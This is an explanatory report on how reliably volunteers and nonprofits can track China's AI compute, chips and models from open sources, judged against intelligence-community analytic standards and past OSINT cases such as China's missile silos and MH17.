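# Can crowdsourced open-source intelligence reliably track foreign frontier AI progress?

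## What does it mean to track another country's AI from open sources?

Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is analysis based only on material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as commercial satellite images, company filings, court papers, trade data, published software, news and social media. People outside government now use it to track AI in other countries, almost always China. They look for data centers, estimate how many specialized chips the country has, and test the models its companies publish. The work counts as crowdsourced when many people contribute and no government assigns it to them. Contributors range from unpaid volunteers to small nonprofits that publish their data and invite corrections.

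The answers matter to US officials, who restrict chip sales to China and need to know whether the restrictions work. They would also matter to any international agreement on AI, because someone would have to detect violations. Talks between Presidents Trump and Xi had produced no signed agreement when Stan (2026) reported on them in September in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

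### Compute, chips and models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A company trains such a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text and other data to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it produces useful output. Inference means running the finished model for users. Both need AI chips, which do many simple calculations at once. The US company Nvidia dominates the market, Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Huawei is the leading Chinese maker. "Compute" means the total calculating capacity of these chips.

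Chips differ so much in speed that a raw count means little, so trackers convert it into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies the number of chips by the peak number of 8-bit operations each can do per second, then divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the figure for one H100. (Eight-bit is a low-precision number format that, as far as Epoch knows, most frontier training runs use.) The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, but these come to only 224,000 H100e.

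The unit is also misleading for the H20 because the formula ignores memory. The H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. The formula also leaves out software and reliability. The German think tank MERICS reported in *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* that Huawei's 910B roughly matched Nvidia's older A100 on paper, but that in practice Huawei's chips suffered frequent random crashes.

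A second measure of a data center is IT power, the electricity available to its computers, excluding cooling and other overheads, in megawatts (MW). It is only a rough guide to compute. On Epoch AI's list, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has the most IT power, 1,037 MW, and 818,000 H100e. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power, 946 MW, but more compute, 1.1 million H100e, because its chips do more work per watt.

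Compute is worth tracking partly because it is physical. Chips have to cross borders or come out of a factory, and a building full of them needs a grid connection and gives off heat. Compute also correlates with capability, at least at the frontier. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) related the scores of 809 language models on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning to their training compute, release date and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier, but only about a third across all 809 models. A single company could train two models that differed more than 40-fold in how efficiently they turned compute into performance.

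So compute helps indicate whether a country can reach the frontier, but much less how good any particular smaller model will be. The findings of Mertens and colleagues also need to be applied with care, because their data stop in March 2025, a long time ago in this field, and they measured the compute that went into individual models. Trackers usually estimate a national total, which may be spread across dozens of companies and in use for inference.

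Models themselves are easier to obtain. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and examine. MERICS points out that the developers withhold the training code and data, so outsiders cannot rebuild the models.

### The US export controls

The controls began in August 2022, when US officials privately told Nvidia that it would need a license for its A100 and H100 chips, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). General rules followed on October 7. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the next three years. Nvidia made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips. The US restricted those in October 2023, and Nvidia brought out the H20. In December 2024 the US extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory on which AI chips depend. A worldwide licensing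 scheme of January 2025 lasted until May, when the Trump administration withdrew it. The administration also demanded licenses for the H20 that spring, then approved sales in August in return for 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the stronger H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but Stan found in September that licensed chips were still not moving. In May 2026 the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that Chinese-headquartered firms need a license even for their operations outside China. The newest step, an interim rule of November 16, 2026, tightens restrictions on sales to third-party data centers abroad that companies from arms-embargoed countries could use, and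 requires new licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

Each round of US export controls changed what analysts had to count. Nvidia's legal sales of A800s and H20s show up in its accounts. Smuggled chips may surface in a court case years later, or never. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents over the internet doesn't enter China, and ChinaTalk calls this remote access the most uncertain part of its estimate.

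### Five things that trackers try to learn

"AI progress" is too vague to measure, and in practice people go after five narrower targets.

Analysts track where a country's data centers are, how much power they have and when they open. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* collects such work, which relies mostly on satellite images and building permits. Analysts also track the flow of legal and smuggled chips into the country, using customs data, company accounts and prosecutions. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate, based on customs and production records, that about 10% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. The Chinese share includes chips made in China, which analysts also track separately through the supply chain, since output is limited by the scarcest input. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis expected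 that input to be high-bandwidth memory.

Outsiders can also run their own tests of the models' quality. But MERICS observed in 2025 that many Chinese companies publish slightly older models and keep their most advanced commercial ones closed.

The last thing to track is what the Chinese state and Chinese companies intend to do. The evidence is speeches, plans, budgets and research papers. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should build an "independent and controllable" AI ecosystem, and MERICS interprets all of Chinese AI policy in terms of that goal. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had earlier tried to make this kind of analysis systematic. Their report, *China's Advanced AI Research*, describes work at some 30 organizations and sets out a pilot project to monitor China's progress toward general AI from open sources.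 But intentions have no unit of measurement, and a government can change them without any change in its computing hardware.

### Who does the tracking

Volunteers and forum writers work with very little money. *Very Early MVPs of AI OSINT*, a set of trials from May 2025 whose code is on Nuño Sempere's GitHub page, shows roughly what they can do with it. The writer bought one satellite image of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. It cost $200, at $8 per square kilometer with a minimum order of 25, and arrived in an hour and a half. The free images on Google Earth were a year or more out of date. This site was easy to find because OpenAI's chief executive had already made its location public, but the writer still concluded that satellite images are better for confirming clues found elsewhere than for finding anything new.

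Forum writers have also been publicly wrong about China. The post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects confident predictions from its own community, including that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete in building general AI. Because these misses were selected afterwards, and the post also records some good calls, they don't give an error rate. They are still a reason not to assume that people who follow the subject closely are well informed about it.

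Nonprofits do much of the systematic counting. Epoch AI, founded in 2021, has a paid staff, gives its datasets away and publishes an address for corrections. The Federation of American Scientists has done comparable work on nuclear arsenals for decades. Think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and newsletters such as ChinaTalk publish single estimates, often with the calculations attached. Some of them ask readers for help. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a companion piece that works from demand, Corvino expects mistakes in his numbers and asks readers to point them out. Under the supply-side article, one reader disputed a claim about training over long distances, and another produced a Chinese official's speech that gave a national compute figure. Reader contributions like these are crowdsourcing in the full sense, but they are quite a small part of the work.

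SemiAnalysis is a different type of tracker, a firm that sells detailed industry data and publishes some of its analysis. Its customers pay for accuracy, but outsiders cannot inspect what they have not bought. Journalists have human sources, which the other trackers mostly lack. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* relied on three people with knowledge of the matter to describe pressure on officials to speed up approvals, but readers cannot question those people. The groups also give one another leads. Epoch AI, for example, first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times.

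Most of the strongest results come from the small paid teams. They buy satellite time, hire specialists and spend months on one model, and Epoch AI's staff vet every data point. Their successes show that public evidence can be enough to track another country's AI, but they are only partial evidence that volunteers could learn as much from it.

### Four tests of reliability

"Reliable" can mean several things, and a tracker may do well on one and badly on another.

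Accuracy is how close an estimate is to the true value. Epoch AI believes that 80% of its estimates of a site's IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it estimates at 100 MW would usually have a true value between about 71 and 140 MW.

An analyst is well calibrated if their stated uncertainty matches how often they are right, so about nine in ten of their 90% confidence intervals should contain the true value. Analysts with inaccurate estimates can still be well calibrated if their ranges are wide enough to reflect their errors. But the stated uncertainty can itself be unclear. ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate of China's compute is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, yet the same article expresses confidence only that the number is right to within an order of magnitude. That is a much wider range, and a reader cannot tell which one to use.

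Coverage is the share of what exists that the tracker has found. Epoch AI estimated that its data center list covered 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because nobody knows the total either. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, so the world figure is a poor guide to coverage of China.

Timeliness is how soon a tracker notices a change. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity in a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a year-old figure can be less than half the current one. There is also a trade-off between speed and accuracy, because permits, court papers and company accounts tend to arrive late.

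### The shortage of ground truth

Three of these tests need a true value, or at least a true total, to compare with, and timeliness needs the date an event actually happened. Such independently known values are called ground truth, and few are available here. Companies treat their chip stocks as trade secrets, smugglers hide theirs, and intelligence agencies classify what they know. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

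Even the best-documented method has rarely been checked against true values. Epoch AI often infers power from cooling capacity, but it has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases. Its estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases, it compared its model's results with other estimates and found that they were between 77% and 118% of those values. It had tuned the model partly on the same values, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Permits are one of the best checks, but while they are common online in the United States, they are much less dependable abroad. An error rate based mainly on American buildings may not hold for Chinese ones.

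Without ground truth to check against, analysts catch mistakes that produce absurd results but can miss smaller ones. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts of power for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, realized that no building of that size could use so much, and found that it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. If the same confusion had produced a 30% error, Epoch might well have missed it.

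Official Chinese figures do not fill the gap. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cites a total of 788 exaflops (788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic for June 2025. The speech that the ChinaTalk reader found gives 1,590 exaflops for the end of the same year. Either China doubled its compute in six months or the two counts cover different things. The reader's comment does not give the number format of the second figure. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per second, so the figure converts to about twice as many H100e if it is 16-bit than if it is 8-bit.

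When estimates can't be verified directly, analysts usually check whether separate methods agree. ChinaTalk's two estimates, one based on chip supply and the other on demand, were nearly the same, even though they were compared only at the end. That is encouraging, but estimates this uncertain can also agree by chance or because both rely on the same published data.

The shortage is worse for some of the five targets than for others. Anyone can retest an open-weight model, and publicly listed Chinese chipmakers have to publish sales figures, which analysts can use to check their earlier estimates. Analysts have almost no such checks for smuggled chips and remote access, so a claim of reliability there rests mostly on whether the reasoning looks sound.

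## What standards do intelligence services apply, and can volunteers meet them?

A reader can check how an analyst reached an estimate even when nobody knows the true value. US intelligence agencies have written rules for this, which Congress called for in a 2004 law after the September 11, 2001 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, set out the rules in directives that anyone can read and follow.

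### The two directives

Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. Volunteers cannot fully meet the last of these, because they have no intercepted messages or secret informants. The directive also lists nine "tradecraft" standards, which are about the analysis itself. An analyst should:

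1. describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods
2. express uncertainty and explain what causes it
3. separate information from assumptions and judgments
4. assess plausible alternative explanations
5. address what matters to the reader, including the implications
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain whether and why a judgment has changed since the last report
8. make accurate judgments
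9. use charts, maps or images where they help

Some of these standards require more than their short versions suggest. Under the third, analysts have to state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. For example, an estimate of a data center's compute from its power supply assumes a certain type of chip, so the analyst should say which one and how a different chip would change the estimate. Under the eighth, analysts shouldn't avoid hard questions for fear of being wrong, and they should word their answers precisely enough for someone to check them later.

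For probabilities, the directive prescribes two sets of terms and advises analysts not to mix them:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
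| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The bands are so wide that two analysts who both write "likely" may mean 56% and 79%, and a reader who has never seen the scale may have a third number in mind. Writing the number avoids the problem. MITRE's *Improving Intelligence Analysis* (2023) recommends that the agencies adopt crowd forecasting platforms, partly because these require exact percentages and record how accurate people were.

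Analysts state the probability of an event separately from their confidence in the evidence and reasoning behind that judgment. Someone who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about a rumor might also give it a 50% chance of being true, but with low confidence, and should expect to revise that number a lot as evidence arrives. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers easily take "high confidence" to mean "very likely".

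The distinction may explain why ChinaTalk gave two very different ranges for China's compute. The narrower range could be its model's output, and the wider one could reflect how much ChinaTalk trusts the model.

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. They also describe what affects the source's credibility, such as its age, its access to the facts, its motives and the possibility of deception. For a complex report, the directive strongly encourages a summary of the sources' overall strengths and weaknesses, including which ones corroborate each other. Web pages change, so the agency has to keep a record of any it cites for at least a year.

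According to Federal News Network, ODNI issued an unclassified standard in December 2024 for citing public data, commercial data and AI-generated material. The standard replaced a 2017 document that was not public, and it calls on agencies to limit the sharing of unevaluated open-source data.

### Grading a source and comparing explanations

Neither directive contains a grading scale for sources. NATO members and the Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) use the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. It gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. The letters are A (completely reliable), B (usually reliable), C (fairly reliable), D (not usually reliable), E (unreliable) and F (the analyst can't judge). The numbers are 1 (confirmed), 2 (probably true), 3 (possibly true), 4 (doubtful),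 5 (improbable) and 6 (the analyst can't judge).

Analysts assign the letter for the source's reliability and the number for the report's credibility separately, so that a good source does not make an improbable story look better. They give a report a 1 only if they are certain it comes from a different source than the information it confirms.

Agencies often teach analysts to compare explanations using the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer Jr. developed for US intelligence. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst removes items that fit every explanation equally well, since these don't help choose between explanations. Next, they add up only the negative scores for each explanation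 and treat the one with the least evidence against it as the most likely. Finally, they check how much the result depends on a few items and list future signs that would change it.

Ignoring the positive scores can produce odd results. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives the example of one hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 and another rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Under ACH, the second ranks higher, although four of the five items fit the first very well. The method also has no step for base rates, meaning how common each explanation is before the analyst looks at the evidence.

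### A worked example

To see how the standards apply, suppose someone posts anonymously that Chinese lab X trained its new model on 50,000 banned chips, and two news sites report it.

The analyst first looks for the original source and saves a copy of the post. Both articles cite the post and add nothing of their own, so there is only one source. This is circular reporting, in which several reports seem to confirm each other but rest on the same original. It is harder to spot when an article credits "industry sources" who have only read the post. Whole estimates can also share inputs, which is a particular problem for estimates of smuggled chips.

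The poster has no known record, so the source gets an F rather than an E, which is for sources that have proved unreliable. The news sites may deserve a B for their own reporting, but not for a claim they only repeated. The information gets a 6 because there is nothing to compare it with. If satellite images then show that lab X has a building with enough power for 50,000 chips, the analyst could change the 6 to a 3, because the building makes the claim possible. The images would not show which chips are inside or how they got there.

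The sentence also contains three claims: that lab X had access to 50,000 chips, that US rules barred it from having them, and that it used all of them to train this model. Each has alternatives. The chips may be H800s bought lawfully before October 2023, or the lab may be renting them in Malaysia. The number may cover the parent company's whole stock, most of which serves users. The poster may also have made the story up, perhaps to move a share price.

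In an ACH table, the post does little to separate these explanations, because someone could have written it under any of them. The building doesn't separate them well either. An invoice from August 2023 would count strongly against the claim that the chips were banned. A statement from the lab that it used only 2,000 chips would count against the claimed number of chips, but less strongly, since a lab that had broken the rules might say the same.

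Splitting the claim also makes it harder to overstate the probability of the whole. Suppose the first part is likely, the second is likely if the first is true, and the third is likely if the first two are true. "Likely" means 55–80%, so the chance that all three are true is between 0.55³ and 0.80³, or 17% to 51%, which is at best about even.

The analyst could then write: "An anonymous post claims that lab X trained its model on 50,000 banned chips. Two news sites repeated the claim without adding evidence. The whole claim is unlikely (20–45%) to be true. Confidence in this judgment is low because it depends on one source with no known track record. A dated invoice or a court filing could change the judgment." A headline with only the word "reportedly" gives the reader neither a probability nor a confidence level. A careful volunteer could do the whole exercise without secret information.

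### Do the standards improve analysis?

Intelligence professionals disagree about the value of Directive 203. According to National Intelligence University (2024), some critics find the standards too elementary to help much and object to using them to grade finished reports. But many critics agree with the defenders that the standards are better than what came before, and that following them "raises the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling".

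A standard is of limited use if people can't agree on whether a report meets it. In an experiment at the University of Melbourne, 15 people graded 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. All had or were studying for research degrees and had marked essays before. After two hours of training, they used a lightly adapted version of ODNI's rating scale that left out the standard on changed judgments. The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient from 0 to 1, on which below 0.40 is poor and 0.60 or more is good. A single person's ratings scored 0.37, averages of three people's ratings scored 0.61, and the average of all 15 scored 0.90.

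So a volunteer group could get a fairly stable grade for its reports by having three outsiders rate them and averaging the scores. But averaging makes almost any noisy measurement more stable, and a stable grade can still be wrong. Some of the raters complained that the scale rewarded headings and visible effort more than good reasoning, and one noted that a report could score highly without answering the question. The experiment did not test whether the highest-graded reports were also the most accurate. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale*, also asked whether the scale is reliable and valid, and noted that the document describing it did not appear to be public.

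The evidence on ACH is more discouraging. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, which first described the method, calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, first had half a day of ACH training. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 clues such as his age and language. The researchers calculated that the most likely tribe had a 46% chance of being correct.

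Of the 25 analysts who used ACH, 36% chose that tribe, compared with 33% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only five followed ACH's rule of counting just the evidence against each explanation. Nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table. Three took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 in the other group.

Mandel and colleagues looked at the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The ACH group was much better at recognizing which clues were useful, but this did not make its answers more accurate. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, though again the difference may be due to chance.

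These two papers count as one experiment because they used the same 50 people, too few to rule out a modest benefit. The puzzle was also much tidier than real intelligence work. Dhami and colleagues doubt that ACH would do better on messier problems, but this is a prediction. In another experiment, the version of ACH that the UK Cabinet Office teaches had no significant effect on confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Across six experiments, ACH had little or no overall benefit for judgment. A study of 24 people that Dhami and colleagues review is more hopeful for volunteers, since ACH reduced confirmation bias in people with no experience as analysts, but not in those who had some.

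Simple arithmetic helped more. Mandel and colleagues replaced each analyst's four probabilities with the closest set that added up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error by 35%, and then averaging the answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Most of the gain from averaging came from canceling out noise, since the error in randomly generated answers fell by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the four tribes more accurately, while averaging the random answers did not. Most of the reduction in error came from combining two or three people's answers, so even a small group of trackers could benefit from making separate estimates before comparing them.

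### Crowds that write intelligence reports

The 64 reports in the Melbourne experiment came from an attempt to have crowds do this kind of analysis. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US agencies, ran a program on crowdsourced reasoning called CREATE from 2017 to 2020. For CREATE, the University of Melbourne built an online platform called SWARM. Each team member writes a report on the problem, comments on other people's reports and revises their own. Members also rate each other's reports from 0 to 100, and the report with the highest average rating becomes the draft of the team's report.

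SWARM's testers in late 2017 included its developers, junior analysts from an intelligence organization and members of the public recruited through Facebook advertisements. Other users rated 40 of the reports, with scores from 10 to 85 and an average of 57. Quality clearly varied a lot, but these ratings are users' own opinions, so they can't show whether the crowd did as well as professionals.

The problems also came with all the information needed to solve them. AI trackers have to find their information and decide what to believe, which is often the harder part. A crowd that reasons well can still reach a wrong conclusion if one of its facts is false.

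### How public AI trackers compare

The best public trackers are more open than the agencies. Directive 206 has agencies remove sourcing information from reports they release to the public. Outsiders can trace and dispute the numbers in Epoch AI's data and ChinaTalk's calculations. Both also state ranges, as the second tradecraft standard would require.

Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) comes closer to the agencies' style. The company, which sells threat intelligence, judged in May 2025 that Chinese models were "likely" three to six months behind American ones and that China was unlikely to "sustainably surpass" the US by 2030. The report links to its sources, often to archived copies, and states its main assumption, that US AI development can keep up its pace.

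The 2030 forecast will still be hard to score because the summary doesn't define "sustainably" and allows for Chinese models to be ahead at times. The report also advises Western governments and companies, which US agencies avoid doing in their own analysis. Directive 203 warns against letting a preferred policy shape a judgment, though giving advice doesn't make the analysis wrong.

Trackers more often fall short on grading sources. They usually provide a link, but a link doesn't show whether the source was in a position to know, and an official filing and an anonymous post can look much the same in a spreadsheet. When The Information cites three people with knowledge of a matter, readers learn something about those people's access but little about their motives. Trackers could add a column for an Admiralty grade with very little effort.

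Trackers also tend to publish one best estimate without the alternatives. The uncertainty range for a building's estimated power usually covers errors in measuring its equipment, but it may leave out the possibility that the analyst has misidentified the equipment, as Epoch AI at first did in Wisconsin, or that the building is used for something else.

Many trackers also do a poor job of telling readers when a judgment has changed. In a live dataset, new figures overwrite old ones. Unless someone logs the changes, readers can't see how often the tracker was wrong or whether its errors leaned in one direction, and they have no past estimates to test its calibration against.

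## How accurate have public open-source investigators been on other subjects?

AI trackers have made few estimates that anyone could later check. Public investigators of nuclear weapons, wars and crimes have a longer record, and in several well-known cases governments, courts or later events have shown who was right.

### China's missile silos

In June 2021, Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth reported that China was building about 120 silos for intercontinental missiles in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. Lewis worked at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, and Eveleth was an incoming student there. They found the silos by looking through commercial satellite photos for weeks, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021).

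Lewis and Eveleth (2021) explained in *Chinese ICBM Silos* that they recognized the sites by the distinctive shelter builders had put over each one. They knew this type of shelter from a missile training area at Jilantai, where parts of a silo were visible outside the shelter. Some images of the new sites also showed a round pit before the shelter went up. The shelters were about 3 km apart across 700 square miles, and trenches connected them in groups of ten to what may be launch control centers. A sharp satellite image covers only about 30 square miles, so the researchers relied on near-daily images from the company Planet, which are less detailed but cover much more ground.

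Other groups soon found more silos. On July 26 Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported finding another 110 near Hami, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*. A US Air Force research institute publicized a third field in August. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, suggested that people who enjoy looking at satellite images of China should "keep looking", according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*.

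Chinese state media called the sites wind farms until 2024, according to WLRN's *Why has China doubled its nuclear capacity in the last decade?* (2026). But in December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos with missiles. The Pentagon's report strongly supports the original claim, although it comes from a rival government that doesn't publish its evidence.

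The researchers did less well on details they couldn't see. They thought the silos were probably for a missile called the DF-41, but the Pentagon now says they hold the DF-31 class. They also first said that construction began after February 2021, then moved the date back to March 2020 after looking at older images. Lewis leaned strongly toward thinking China would build more silos than missiles and move the missiles around to confuse an attacker, while Eveleth was neutral. The US once planned a similar scheme, with 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles. The three fields can hold up to 320 missiles, so a Pentagon count of "more than 100" doesn't settle whether Lewis was right.

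FAS still monitors the silo fields, but Korda wrote in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (January 2026) that the images did not provide enough evidence to confirm the Pentagon's number. Korda suggested the number may come from human informants or intercepted signals. Overhead images also provide little evidence of whether the silos work. Some had malfunctioning lids, which the Pentagon blamed on corruption.

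The FAS researchers also publish a count of China's whole arsenal. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 600 warheads, and the Pentagon's figure for 2024 was in the low 600s. The two counts aren't independent, though. For example, the detailed table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) uses the Pentagon's figure of 300 launchers for intermediate-range missiles and assumes that about a third of them have a nuclear role.

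### The 3,000 warheads

Ten years before the silo discoveries, a much larger group got the size of China's nuclear arsenal badly wrong. Phillip Karber, a professor at Georgetown University, had his students study the tunnels where China hides missiles. Over three years, about 20 students translated 1.5 million Chinese characters, according to VOA. *Georgetown Students Expose China's Nuclear Weapons Secrets*, in The Fiscal Times, describes the long evenings they also spent reviewing television clips of missiles. In 2011 Karber announced that China might have 3,000 miles of tunnels and as many as 3,000 warheads. Most estimates at the time were 300 warheads or fewer.

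The students had worked hard, but some of their sources were poor. One was a fictionalized television show, according to Space War's *US experts skeptical over report on China nuclear force*. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the high warhead number came from an article in the Hong Kong magazine *The Trend*, not, as Karber maintained, from an official Chinese document. In a post quoted by Space Daily's *US experts skeptical over report on China nuclear force*, Kulacki wrote that neither Karber nor the students had found and evaluated the original.

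Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, tested the number against the materials that China would have needed:

| Material | Needed for 3,000 warheads | China's estimated stock | Warheads the stock could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 9–12 tons | 1.8 tons | 450–600 |
| Highly enriched uranium | 45–75 tons | 16 tons | 640–1,060 |

Each warhead needs plutonium, and China had enough for only about 600. China was also unlikely to have turned all of its material into weapons. Kristensen looked at the missiles and aircraft that could carry warheads, and estimated that China had about 240 warheads. Karber's study had counted every missile, including short-range types that mostly carry ordinary explosives.

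The students misread a satellite image too. They identified a valley near Kunming as a base for DF-31 missiles, apparently because of a post on a Chinese military forum. Kristensen placed a scale picture of a DF-31 launcher on the image and showed that the roads and supposed tunnel entrances were too narrow for it. The buildings looked more like an ammunition depot.

Karber's method of estimating warheads from tunnels was also weak. A country with few missiles has good reason to hide them well, and the Carnegie Endowment (2011) argued that China might plausibly dig 3,000 miles of tunnels to protect a small force. The students did better on the tunnels themselves, which almost no one had studied publicly.

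Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many warheads China had in 2011. But if the Pentagon is right that China had only a little over 600 in 2024, after years of rapid growth, then the estimate of 3,000 for 2011 was far too high.

The specialists were less successful at forecasting. Kristensen took a 2009 US intelligence judgment to mean that no vast expansion was in sight, yet China has since more than doubled its arsenal. Earlier official forecasts had been too high, as when the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China would have 818 warheads by 1994. The plutonium limit was a good check on the stock in 2011, but it would stop working if China produced more plutonium, and Korda reports that China is building two reactors that could make more.

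### The missile that hit Flight MH17

On July 17, 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Bellingcat, a group that the British blogger Eliot Higgins had founded that week, collected photos and videos showing a Buk, a mobile anti-aircraft missile launcher, in territory held by pro-Russian separatists. Volunteers compared buildings, roads and trees in the pictures with satellite images to work out where each was taken, and used shadows to estimate the time.

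They then looked for the same launcher in videos of a Russian military convoy from June 2014. Dents, paint marks and damage to a side panel matched. In November 2014 Bellingcat reported that the launcher came from Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, based in Kursk.

The official Joint Investigation Team, led by Dutch prosecutors, reached the same conclusion about the brigade in May 2018. In November 2022 a Dutch court found that a Buk missile fired from a separatist-held field had brought down the plane and that the launcher had come from Russia. It convicted three men in their absence and acquitted a fourth. The official investigators used some of the same pictures as Bellingcat, but they also had intercepted phone calls, witnesses and missile fragments, so their work was a much more independent check on Bellingcat's conclusion than two news sites repeating one post would be.

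Bellingcat also tried to work out which soldiers might have operated the launcher, but that work has not been confirmed. In 2023 the official investigators said they did not have enough evidence to prosecute the crew.

### Counting lost tanks in Ukraine

The Oryx blog, run by the Dutch analysts Stijn Mitzer and Joost Oliemans, began counting the equipment both sides lost after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It adds a tank or truck only if a photo or video shows the loss. Each entry links to the image and gives the vehicle's type and whether it was destroyed, damaged, abandoned or captured, so readers can check it and report mistakes.

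The total is a lower bound because people don't photograph every loss or publish every photo. Vehicles that burn far behind the front are especially easy to miss. Other errors can inflate one side's total. Two photos of one wreck from different angles may become two entries, and it is easy to assign a loss to the wrong side because both armies use Soviet-designed tanks. But these errors are probably few compared with the losses that no one photographs.

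Nobody can say how far Oryx's count falls below the true number of losses, because both governments keep their own losses secret and exaggerate the enemy's. The count's accuracy is therefore unproven, though its method is a success. A fall in the monthly count may mean fewer losses or just fewer photos. Counts of smuggled chips based on court cases have the same problem, because a fall may only mean that prosecutors brought fewer cases.

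### The wrong suspects in Boston

After two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon on April 15, 2013, users of the discussion site Reddit set up a forum to find the bombers. They searched photos of the crowd for people with large backpacks. Many innocent spectators fitted that description, and users circled several of them in the photos. On April 18 the New York Post put a picture of two men on its front page and reported that investigators were looking for them. Neither had anything to do with the attack, and one was a 17-year-old runner.

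That evening the FBI published photos of the real suspects and asked for help identifying them. Reddit users decided that one looked like a university student who had been missing for a month. A false report then spread on Twitter that police had named the student on their radio, which seemed to confirm the match. The next morning the authorities named two brothers, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. By then, strangers had sent abusive messages to the student's family. A few days later the student was found dead, and Reddit's general manager apologized.

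The feedback was unusually fast, but it came after the harm. The forum did not require users to check a name before posting it, and they had no access to the evidence that could have ruled out innocent people.

### AI-made images

AI-generated images now make photos harder to use as evidence. In June 2025 Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, and a short black-and-white video appeared to show the explosion at the gate. News organizations in several countries published it before researchers concluded that it was probably made with AI. Because the strike was real and had damaged the gate, a journalist could have confirmed the place and the event and still accepted the video.

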